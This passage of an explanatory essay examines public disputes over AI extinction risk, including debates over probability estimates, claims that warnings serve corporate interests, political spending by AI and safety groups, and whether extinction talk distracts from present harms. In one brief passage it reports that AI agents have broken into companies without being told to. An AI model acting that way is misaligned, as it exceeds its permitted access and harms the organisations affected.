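There is less evidence about AI itself. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found in 2025 that headlines about AI catastrophe make readers more worried about it, but this doesn't show whether those readers also give up. No published experiment appears to have tested the word "doomer", though it would be cheap to give two groups the same argument and tell one of them that a doomer wrote it.

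Even good evidence of harm would not show that the forecasts are false. If a doctor's blunt manner makes patients skip their treatment, she should choose her words better, but her manner doesn't make the diagnosis wrong.

### Moods with decimal points

In a line Robbins picked out, Pinker complains that stated probabilities of extinction are "moods with decimal points". He notes that Alexander has put the danger at between one in five and one in three, and that this makes it likelier than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination.

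The Rubio figure comes from a betting market that will be settled in 2028, where people lose money if they are wrong, but nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out.

Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, makes a related objection to Hubinger's figure. Nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one, yet journalists and the public assume that "10%" is an expert estimate when they hear it from the head of alignment science at Anthropic. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, jokes that people who find it frustrating to keep every part of the question in mind can just make up a number.

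Alexander defends calculating probabilities. The usual argument for doing so is that everyone who makes a decision about AI relies on some estimate, and stating it lets others dispute it. A listener can infer from "more than 10%" that Hubinger would not accept 1%, whereas "possible" could describe either figure.

Both sides have a point, because a number can express a real belief and still be very unstable. In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, members of the public who answered in percentages typically put the chance that AI would cause extinction this century at a few per cent. When the researchers instead asked for odds of "one in so many" and gave examples of other rare events, the typical answer fell to something like one in tens of millions, which suggests the answers were close to being moods rather than estimates. Specialists who have thought about the question for years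 may be steadier, but they should expect listeners to ask how they got their number and whether they would have given the same one last month.

### Arguments and insults

The quarrel over conduct began before the letters. In a passage that Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reproduced, Pinker criticized the reasoning behind worries about AI extinction, saying the worries were "unmoored" from evolutionary biology, psychology and the history of technology. But he also characterized the worriers themselves, writing that they shared a bad habit of thought, "not to mention membership", with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist movements.

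In September 2026, Alexander accused Pinker of saying, or boosting others who said, that fear of AI comes from being male, that people with "unconventional lifestyles" can't be trusted, and that people who worry about AI are paranoid. Pinker apologised for any accidental offence, praised Alexander's brilliance and integrity, and said he had never called Alexander names. He stood by calling most doomer scenarios "preposterous", arguing that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. That distinction is sound, but it doesn't fully answer the charge, because someone who doesn't insult an opponent can still pass on other people's insults.

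Alexander was more open about his intentions. He agreed with Pinker that live debates are bad for finding the truth, but said that finding the truth had never been his purpose. He considered Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and wanted to read it back to him on a stage and watch him squirm, asking "Really? *Really?*" after each sentence. He promised to deal with the arguments first and impugn Pinker's honour afterwards. Pinker used "Really? Really?" as the heading for the first part of his reply.

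By November both were making moral accusations. Robbins reports that Pinker called concern for machine suffering "depraved", and that Alexander compared people who dismiss such suffering to surgeons who once operated on infants without anaesthetic.

Alexander and Pinker are closer on policy than the tone suggests. Both think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it. Robbins adds that neither wants a ban, but this is only partly true of Alexander, who backs a global pause and, by Robbins's own account, sees only two acceptable futures, one in which alignment research succeeds and one with a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours. Alexander also favours limits on computing power, whereas Pinker's safeguards include making companies liable for the harm they cause. Both also see value in bets. Pinker suggested in his first letter that these should be about verifiable predictions,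 and the two could still agree on some.

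## The charge that warnings about AI serve corporate interests

Jacob Coxon was answering a common suspicion when he denied that his warning was a marketing stunt. Companies that sell AI also say it might kill everyone, and many people conclude that the companies must gain something by saying so. Critics have offered three explanations: the warnings advertise how powerful the product is, they invite rules that will shut out rivals, or they express an ideology common in Silicon Valley. Each explanation needs different evidence, and the ideological one doesn't require anyone to be insincere.

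### Advertising by alarm

The charge of hype runs as follows:

1. A machine that could wipe out humanity would have to be extraordinarily capable.
2. Customers and investors pay for capability.
3. So an AI company gains when people believe its product could wipe out humanity.
4. Therefore companies issue the warnings because they gain from them.

Even if AI companies profit from warnings about AI, it takes more evidence to show that the warnings are insincere, because people sometimes profit from saying what they believe. Such evidence could be a memo in which executives planned the warnings as publicity, or a pattern of warnings that grew stronger before each round of fundraising and were milder in private. Coxon reported that executives instead spoke more calmly to the press than to one another.

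OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019 is a good example for the critics. In February the company held back the full version, citing the risk of misuse, and newspapers around the world described it as too dangerous to release. In November OpenAI released it, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. The company had gained a great deal of publicity for a model too weak to correctly answer who was president in 1880. But Alexander describes Dario Amodei, who worked there at the time, as constantly telling colleagues that their work was too dangerous to release, so the caution may have been both sincere and good for business.

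Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that repeats an industry's claims and only changes the verdict from good to bad. For example, a critic who denounces a company's advertisements for controlling what people want has accepted the company's boast without checking it. LeCun (2023), then chief AI scientist at Meta, called Vinsel's essay excellent and defined criti-hype as work that "magnifies the imagined dangers of a new technology". Meta had its own reasons to welcome the idea. Vice interviewed Vinsel for a podcast that applied the word to AI doom. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises his later complaint that scholars who publicly deplore the harms of technology tend to study newly fashionable technologies that are hardly in use.

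Criti-hype is a real fault, but the only way to identify it is to find out what the technology can do. In 2021, a critic who worried that AI agents would break into companies without being told to would have seemed fooled by the industry's marketing. Agents have since done so, and AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The claim that AI could kill everyone is still untested.

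The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, makes a better case than the simple charge of hype, because his argument doesn't depend on anyone lying. He argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate, helped by a long tradition of stories about thinking machines and a political culture unused to questioning technologists. The industry, he says, has promoted a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand, so well that its leaders "now seem to believe this myth themselves". When Geoffrey Hinton called a 10% chance of extinction "not unreasonable" on the BBC's Newsnight, the presenter only said "Wow. Oh my god." Ball thinks journalists should have asked where the figure came from, instead of assuming that whoever builds a technology knows best what it will do.

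Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, likewise accepts that the insiders are sincere but sees no reason for anyone else to believe them. Both critics are right that skill at building AI doesn't guarantee skill at forecasting its effects. That is a reason to give Hinton's percentage less weight, but it doesn't affect Stuart Russell's argument about the off switch, which readers can judge for themselves. Ball also points out that the warnings go back at least to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which makes it unlikely that today's companies invented them to sell chatbots.

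### Rules that shut out rivals

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Applied to AI, the charge is:

1. Fear of catastrophe leads governments to license or inspect AI developers.
2. Complying with such rules costs a small company nearly as much as a large one.
3. So the rules help large companies against small ones.
4. Therefore large companies spread the fear in order to get the rules.

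A $5 million inspection would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company that brings in $10 billion, but half the revenue of one that brings in $10 million. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most capable models, and OpenAI could have afforded licensing more easily than most companies. The following month Marc Andreessen compared the safety movement to "Baptists and bootleggers", the economist Bruce Yandle's name for a coalition in which religious campaigners, who can be entirely sincere, want bars closed on Sundays and illegal sellers of alcohol quietly profit. *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, similarly argues that fear of superintelligence is making the industry more concentrated and less transparent. According to Longterm Wiki, a 2025 paper in the journal *AI & Society* also found safety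 rules especially vulnerable to regulatory capture.

This charge is easier to test than the charge of hype, because companies have to say which rules they want. Anthropic endorsed a 2025 California law that puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those duties fall on Anthropic but not on its smaller competitors, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the charge were true.

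Other large interests have been paying to prevent regulation. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes how figures from OpenAI and Andreessen's investment firm funded super PACs to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers behind them. (A super PAC is a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates.) These donors want a single set of national rules to override state laws. If the industry ended up writing those rules, that would be regulatory capture too, but this kind works better when people aren't afraid of AI.

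The charge better fits the proposal to "pace" the most advanced AI, which Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all supported in some form in 2026. An agreement to slow down could preserve the lead of whoever is ahead when it begins, so critics should check whether its terms restrict the leaders at least as much as the companies trailing them.

### TESCREAL

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres proposed the name TESCREAL in 2023 for a "bundle" of seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four look forward to technology that transforms human life, perhaps beyond recognition. Rationalists try to reason without bias, effective altruists try to do the most good with a given amount of money, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the far future. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the institute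 Gebru founded, offers the idea as an explanation of why so many companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most intellectual work.

The argument, when applied to warnings about AI, has these steps:

1. The movements in the bundle expect superintelligence to bring either utopia or extinction.
2. They grew out of the eugenics of the twentieth century and keep many of its prejudices.
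3. Their members have shaped both the companies that build AI and the groups that warn about it.
4. So the warnings express this ideology, and the language of safety helps its believers avoid answering for the harm they do.

In their 2024 paper in *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres recommend that researchers stop trying to build a seemingly all-knowing machine and instead build systems for defined tasks, which people can work out how to make safe.

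The third step has good support. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to safety research, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Karpf says that practically the entire safety community belongs to the rationalist community, but this leaves out Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who came to the subject from mainstream computer science.

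The second step supports the conclusion less than it appears to. Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, who did much to create modern statistics, were both committed eugenicists, yet nobody rejects a medical trial for using their methods. Inherited prejudice could explain why a movement overlooks certain victims, but it doesn't affect whether a superintelligent machine would be controllable.

The TESCREAL label also covers people who want opposite things, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Andreessen, so knowing that someone belongs to the bundle doesn't tell you whether they will warn about AI. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the term is informative. (Open Philanthropy has funded Asterisk, the magazine that published Brennan's essay.) Torres can correctly answer that both men believe superintelligence is possible and enormously important, but whether that belief is right is the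 point in dispute.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and has donated to work on AI risk, shows more precisely how a sincere belief can serve a company. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) sets out a fallback plan in case governments fail to agree on a global pause. Companies that take alignment seriously would get as far ahead as possible, then stop together and use their lead to do safety research. Buterin objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026) that in practice this amounts to "we are the good guys, and so we should accelerate". That is a little unfair, since Alexander would much prefer the global pause. But some people do reason this way, and the more dangerous they sincerely believe AI to be, the more important it seems that careful people build it first, which can justify a company's continued growth.

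### Alexander's reply

In October 2026, Alexander called the stories of a corporate plot "clearly false" and gave three reasons.

He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a survey of mostly academics, as well as people who gave something up to speak. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Hinton left Google in 2023 after ten years there. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and runs an AI company worth $3 billion, isn't worried.

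This is strong evidence against hype and regulatory capture as general explanations, because outsiders don't profit from either. It is weak evidence against the ideological explanation, since outsiders can hold the same ideology and may depend on grants from the same donors. Alexander adds that company staff are no more likely to raise the alarm than outsiders or people who have left. But similar levels of concern inside and outside the companies don't show that working there has no effect on what people say, because worried people may join to work on safety and the most worried may then resign.

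His second point is that company leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies. Amodei took part in a strategy discussion with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, when he had no job in the technology industry. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he worried competition would push safety aside and hoped the organisations could learn to cooperate. He also hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley told the New Yorker that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept asking how this would help them raise money. In February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

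These records rule out the idea that either man made up the danger to sell a product. But the leaders still aren't independent witnesses, because their beliefs about AI influenced their decision to found these companies. In 2015 most computer scientists thought human-level AI was remote, and the people willing to stake their careers on it were largely those who already expected it to change everything. The founders of AI companies agree that AI is immensely powerful partly because people who doubted this didn't found AI companies.

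An old belief can also become useful to a company later. Anthropic attracts staff by taking the danger of AI seriously, so it has less reason to examine that belief than it would if the belief drove applicants away.

Alexander also argues that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". Airlines don't sell tickets by talking about crashes. In Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), Rick Claypool of the campaign group Public Citizen says the companies underestimated how much people dislike systems that, by the industry's own account, will "automate jobs and maybe kill us all". In November 2026 American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. These votes aren't clear evidence about the effect of extinction warnings, because a Gallup poll reported in Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that people who oppose a data centre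 near their home mainly cite the environment and their quality of life.

Investors have reacted differently from voters. Campaign Legal Center values both OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion, so years of warnings have not scared investors away. Companies also do foolish things. The industry spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2026 elections, and in October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The foolishness of a plan is some evidence that nobody adopted it, but it is weaker evidence than the record from 2013.

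### The campaign against the safety groups

People who call AI safety a paid campaign also have funders. After Coxon's resignation, Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets attacking people who warn about AI. He sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying safety to the "woke left" and criticising the evaluator METR. All nine had long been in use, but they became much more common just after the resignation. Many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, to Andreessen's firm, or to industry-linked groups such as Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action.

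Johnston concedes that safety groups are well funded too, and that some of the loudest critics have no known connection to the industry. He searched for hostile posts and then looked at who wrote them, but people with similar interests often say similar things on the same day without coordinating. He also has a side in the dispute, since his publication, Model Republic, belongs to the Midas Project, which campaigns against what it sees as recklessness by AI companies.

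Philip Dowdell's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (Model Republic, 2026) gives firmer evidence of payment. Dowdell followed shortened links in posts on X and found that they passed through a tracking address that appears to belong to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays influencers by the click. More than 80 influencers had probably been paid to promote articles. Most of the articles were pro-industry, some attacked "AI doomers", and only three urged caution about AI. Few of the influencers disclosed any payment, but one post was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI, a group connected to Brockman, Andreessen and Andreessen's partner Ben Horowitz. Urban Legend declined to comment.

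The other side makes the same accusation. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* claims that effective altruists built a fake grassroots movement to win over American conservatives. Its publisher, Jordan Schachtel, is a senior policy adviser at Innovation Council Action, whose funders are not public. That is a good reason to check his claim, but he could still be right about who funds the group Humans First, and financial records could settle the question.

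### What each side has spent

AI super PACs on both sides spent $79 million on 68 congressional races in the 2026 elections, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White, whose newsletter is reader-supported. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, puts the total for AI and cryptocurrency at $250 million, $170 million of it from cryptocurrency. Campaign Legal Center's figure for AI is higher, at over $180 million, because it counts what AI companies and a few executives and investors gave to political groups, whether or not the groups had spent it.

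Leading the Future, the main network opposed to strict AI rules, started in August 2025 with about $100 million in donations and pledges. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each and that Brockman and his wife were also among the largest donors. The network's main rival, Public First, supports stronger safeguards. Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on the condition that none of it be spent on elections.

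The two networks took opposite sides in a Democratic primary in New York, where Alex Bores, co-author of a state AI safety law, was a candidate. Leading the Future spent just over $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Josh Vlasto, a spokesman for Leading the Future, told Semafor that Bores was a tool of effective altruism (*Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*).

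By October, official filings showed that Leading the Future had received no new donations in the previous quarter (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Brockman had withdrawn a further $25 million after OpenAI staff protested. Safety candidates were still receiving money, some of it from employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. On this evidence, the industry is paying for both sides, and its members disagree about regulation.

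Little of the advertising informed voters about that disagreement. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One ad praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", while another promoted a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior".

Neither network is fully open about its money. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* points out that Leading the Future's super PAC names its donors, whereas Public First relies on a nonprofit that doesn't have to. This criticism is more credible because it goes against Transformer's own side. Transformer's publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, receives money from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). But Leading the Future also funds Build American AI, which keeps its other donors secret. Bot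 Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites Sledge's analysis that the network routed over $30 million through new Delaware companies, a practice that one watchdog considers illegal.

Outside elections, the safety side has had wealthy supporters for longer. The researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt told Fortune (2025) that Dustin Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried had together given more than $1 billion to work on existential risk from AI. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave by far the most, through Open Philanthropy. The foundation denied promoting science-fiction gloom and said technology had greatly improved human lives.

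The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, gives a far higher figure for the same donor network, $5.9 billion, and the New York Post reported that sum as spending on doomerism. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the Post's presentation deceptive. The $5.9 billion probably includes a lot of money for other causes, since most of Coefficient Giving's grants have gone to fields such as global health.

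### When a speaker's motive is evidence

A speaker's motive matters most when listeners have to take their word for something. Outsiders can't examine an unreleased model to check a company's claim that it alarmed the company's own researchers. A company that benefits from sounding powerful might make this claim whether or not it was true, so the claim alone should change few minds. Kokotajlo's warning deserves more weight because he risked $2 million to be free to give it.

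People can check the steps of an argument for themselves, so Russell's argument would be no weaker if Anthropic had paid him to write it. To refute it, an opponent has to find a false premise or a step that doesn't follow. The same is true of arguments from Andreessen or LeCun.

Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) attacks METR because its chief executive has supported open borders and it works with RAND, a research organisation with large government contracts. The chief executive's views on immigration are irrelevant to whether METR measured a model correctly, and other laboratories can repeat many of its tests. METR's relations with AI companies matter more when it reports on private records, as it did after the Hugging Face attack, because readers can't see those records.

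Money also affects which arguments people hear. Even if every article an influencer promotes for a fee were accurate, readers would still get a false idea of how many people agree with it. Knowing who paid helps readers correct that impression, though it doesn't show which articles are wrong.

Companies could make their motives matter less by publishing the evidence behind their warnings. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Hashim and Irwin quote, described a friend at Anthropic who cited inside information in predicting that AI would beat people at AI research within nine months. Patel replied that anyone who really believes this should publish the evidence.

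## The charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Many critics argue that talk of extinction, even when sincere, does harm by drawing attention and money away from more urgent problems. They say governments and newspapers neglect the people AI is already hurting while they discuss a machine takeover. This is a claim about cause and effect, so evidence can count for or against it regardless of anyone's motives.

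### The letters of 2023

The complaint became prominent in spring 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March, called on AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to step in if they wouldn't. More than 27,000 people had signed by early May, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk. The letter raised the possibility of machines that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", but it also mentioned propaganda and lost jobs. Its demands included watermarks to identify AI-generated material, independent audits and liability for harm.

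A footnote in the letter calling for an AI pause cited the "stochastic parrots" paper among research on the risks of AI with "human-competitive intelligence". This was an odd use of a paper that had denied that language models understand anything. Its four authors replied on 31 March. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, which they had proposed themselves in 2021, but they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, and considered it dangerous to be distracted by fantasies of utopia or apocalypse (Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). According to DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, the harms are already here and come from the people and companies that deploy the systems. Margaret Mitchell said that ignoring them was "a privilege that some of us don't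 have" (Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

The Future of Life Institute answered the same day in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023). It called discrimination, misinformation and environmental damage "deeply concerning", pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act, and said that present and future dangers were "not mutually exclusive challenges".

The Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Unlike the March letter, it did not mention propaganda or lost jobs. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, mentioned misinformation and malicious use in the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), but far fewer people read that than the statement.

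Tech Policy Press' *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future* points out that Sam Altman signed the statement on extinction risk while the EU was preparing rules on copyright, privacy and policing, and that he had recently suggested such rules might drive OpenAI out of Europe. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and management software that cheats workers out of their wages. They argued that company research was steering regulators towards imaginary scenarios, and gave as an example the "toothless" voluntary commitments that AI companies made to President Biden that summer.

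Journalists began to describe a "schism" between AI ethics and AI safety. Bender objected in July 2023 that the word was ahistorical, because the two groups had never been one. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) gives a history that largely supports her. Ethics research grew out of work on algorithmic bias and the social study of science, while safety research has roots in mid-twentieth-century control theory, and the two communities have often had little to do with each other. The paper also identifies common ground, as Häggström does, since both communities distrust the companies' commitment to responsible AI and support many of the same rules.

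### What the charge assumes

The charge has three premises:

1. Attention and money for dealing with AI's harms are limited.
2. Talk of extinction takes a share of them.
3. That share would otherwise go to present harms.
4. Therefore talk of extinction leaves present harms with less attention and money.

Nobody seriously disputes the first two. A parliament sits for a limited number of days, and a hearing on superintelligence takes up one of them. The third is much less certain. Suppose a regulator has ten inspectors and moves three of them from checking hiring software to testing whether models would help someone make a bioweapon. Work on present harms has then lost three inspectors. But if the legislature, fearing catastrophe, pays for five new inspectors to do the bioweapons tests, nobody has to be moved. Much of the money for research on extinction comes from donors who care about extinction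 in particular and might otherwise have spent it on something unrelated to AI.

Even if all three premises are true, it doesn't follow that people should talk less about extinction. A fire alarm takes attention away from a lecture, but it is a distraction only if there is no fire. In June 2023 *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher who had signed the pause letter, replied in *Big bang, low bar* that a bad enough disaster matters even if it is unlikely, an argument for caution that Baum had also made. This argument doesn't settle how much attention extinction should get, or whose concerns should get less as a result.

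*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the charge from critics' statements in the press. It lists four claims: that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies turn public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet. For each claim, the paper examines whether the effect occurs, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would take attention from present harms.

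Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence of causation. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry about extinction. Executives also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, where they played down the risks. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the charge is largely unsupported, although they accept that there may be some trade-offs. For instance, removing prejudice from training data might do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

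The paper is right that the critics had mostly asserted the causal link without supporting it, though their claim could still be true. Some of the paper's own evidence is also thin. As a sign that companies attend to present harms, it cites Google's chief executive calling biased images from the Gemini model "unacceptable", but a company can apologise for an embarrassing product and still prefer to talk about the distant future. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter.

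### Testing the public's concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested whether stories about extinction push other worries out of people's minds. The 10,800 participants were recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real ones, rewritten by ChatGPT in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results.

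Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table gives the change in the average rating among people who read the extinction headlines. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

| Rating | February 2024 (3,000 Americans) | May 2024 (1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons) | June 2024 (4,800 Americans) |
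|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 looks like distraction, and after correction for multiple testing it just missed the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.051). The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and without it three or four would look significant by chance even if all were false. The larger June study found no such fall, though it wasn't an exact repeat, because participants rated every statement instead of one of each kind. In all groups, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

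This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs, at least for the length of a survey. It can't show what months of such coverage would do. Participants could also rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, so the ratings don't capture the trade-off a foundation faces when it divides a limited budget between organisations. The first two studies also asked participants to rank harms, which does force a choice, but the article bases its conclusion on the ratings.

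Some people on the safety side draw a stronger conclusion from the result. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the experiments as evidence about individuals and leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

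### Money, laws and column inches

Swoboda and colleagues also relied on checks that an AI governance researcher made in late 2023, after months of heavy coverage of extinction. He compared Google searches before and after that spring. Searches for "AI ethics", "algorithmic bias" and several of the organisations that work on them had gone up. In a simple statistical model, more interest in extinction went with less interest in copyright but more interest in Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League. Critics such as Bender gained Twitter followers faster than before.

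Funding for work on present harms also continued. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. That November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic risks.

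These figures rule out a sudden collapse but not distraction, because ChatGPT had made every AI topic more prominent. If grants for work on present harms doubled when they would otherwise have tripled, talk of extinction would have done real damage and the figures would still show growth. Nor did anyone count the hours legislators spent on each subject, the projects research funders turned down, or the stories editors dropped for another piece about extinction. Someone could at least count the hours, since parliaments publish their records.

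One result also favoured the critics. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction, and the other covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together. The British organisers said that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and job losses. They may have been right, but the critics had predicted that a government would say this.

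More recent figures on research complicate the charge. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of how researchers treat harm to Black communities, reports that safety is overtaking ethics in mainstream publications. Of 2,182 safety papers, however, only 28, or 1.3%, addressed catastrophic risk. Most described what a model does, such as giving forbidden answers when a user tricks it, and 37% named no harm. None named Black communities. So if safety research is crowding out work on racial harm, very little of it does so by discussing extinction. Some authors may worry about catastrophe without mentioning it in their abstracts, but such papers would hardly count as talk of extinction.

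### Who sets the agenda

Many critics would say that these tests don't address their complaint, which is about who gets to decide which dangers matter. Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns* (2023) announced a letter of 8 May 2023 in which sixteen experts, including Timnit Gebru, made this complaint. All sixteen were women or nonbinary, and many came from poorer countries. They objected that journalists relied on wealthy white men to explain AI's dangers. Newspapers had just published long profiles of Geoffrey Hinton, while people who had warned for years about surveillance and harassment found that officials treated their concerns as negligible. The week before the letter, the White House had invited the heads of Google and Microsoft to discuss responsible AI.

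*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* extends the complaint to rich countries as a whole, accusing them of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". Its example is Kenya, where disinformation campaigns were doing damage before language models arrived.

Surveys of the public can't answer this, because a voter may care about biased software and still have no influence over who testifies about it. The guest lists are public, and the critics have a point about them, but it is less clear that talk of extinction is to blame. Google and Microsoft would probably have been at the White House even if the meeting had been only about bias, since they make the products. If the problem is who gets invited, inviting other people would be more effective than changing the subject.

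### Marcetic's version

Branko Marcetic revived the charge in *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here*, published in Jacobin on 24 September 2026, about two weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. He calls the debate about extinction largely beside the point, because flawed AI is already doing immense harm in the hands of people who trust it too much. He doesn't dismiss the fear of superintelligence, however, and he thinks people should find out what happened in the Hugging Face attack.

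Marcetic's main example comes from CNN. In spring 2026 an American military analyst used a chatbot to help write a report on the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot's output included a false claim that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to board the ship, and planes were already in the air when officials looked into the report and cancelled the operation. Marcetic also cites reporting on an American strike that killed scores of Iranian schoolgirls. Staff had used Maven, a system made by Palantir, to cut target selection from hours to a few minutes, and had wrongly assumed that it would catch any errors.

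These cases are a strong argument for restricting military use of AI, but they don't show that the debate about extinction caused anyone to neglect the problem. CNN published its story about the ship on 18 September, at the height of that debate, which it also covered. One story proves little about editors in general, but the charge has to be supported with evidence of this kind, and this story is evidence against it.

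The ship case also makes it harder to separate present harms from existential ones. Marcetic notes that a war between the United States and China could turn nuclear, in which case an ordinary chatbot error would have contributed to a catastrophe without any superintelligence. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen had already argued in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) that existing AI can worsen other existential dangers through its effects on politics and society. The pause letter cited their paper in the same footnote as the parrots paper. On their view, checking a chatbot's claims before planes take off would address both present harms and the risk of extinction.

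### The reverse charge

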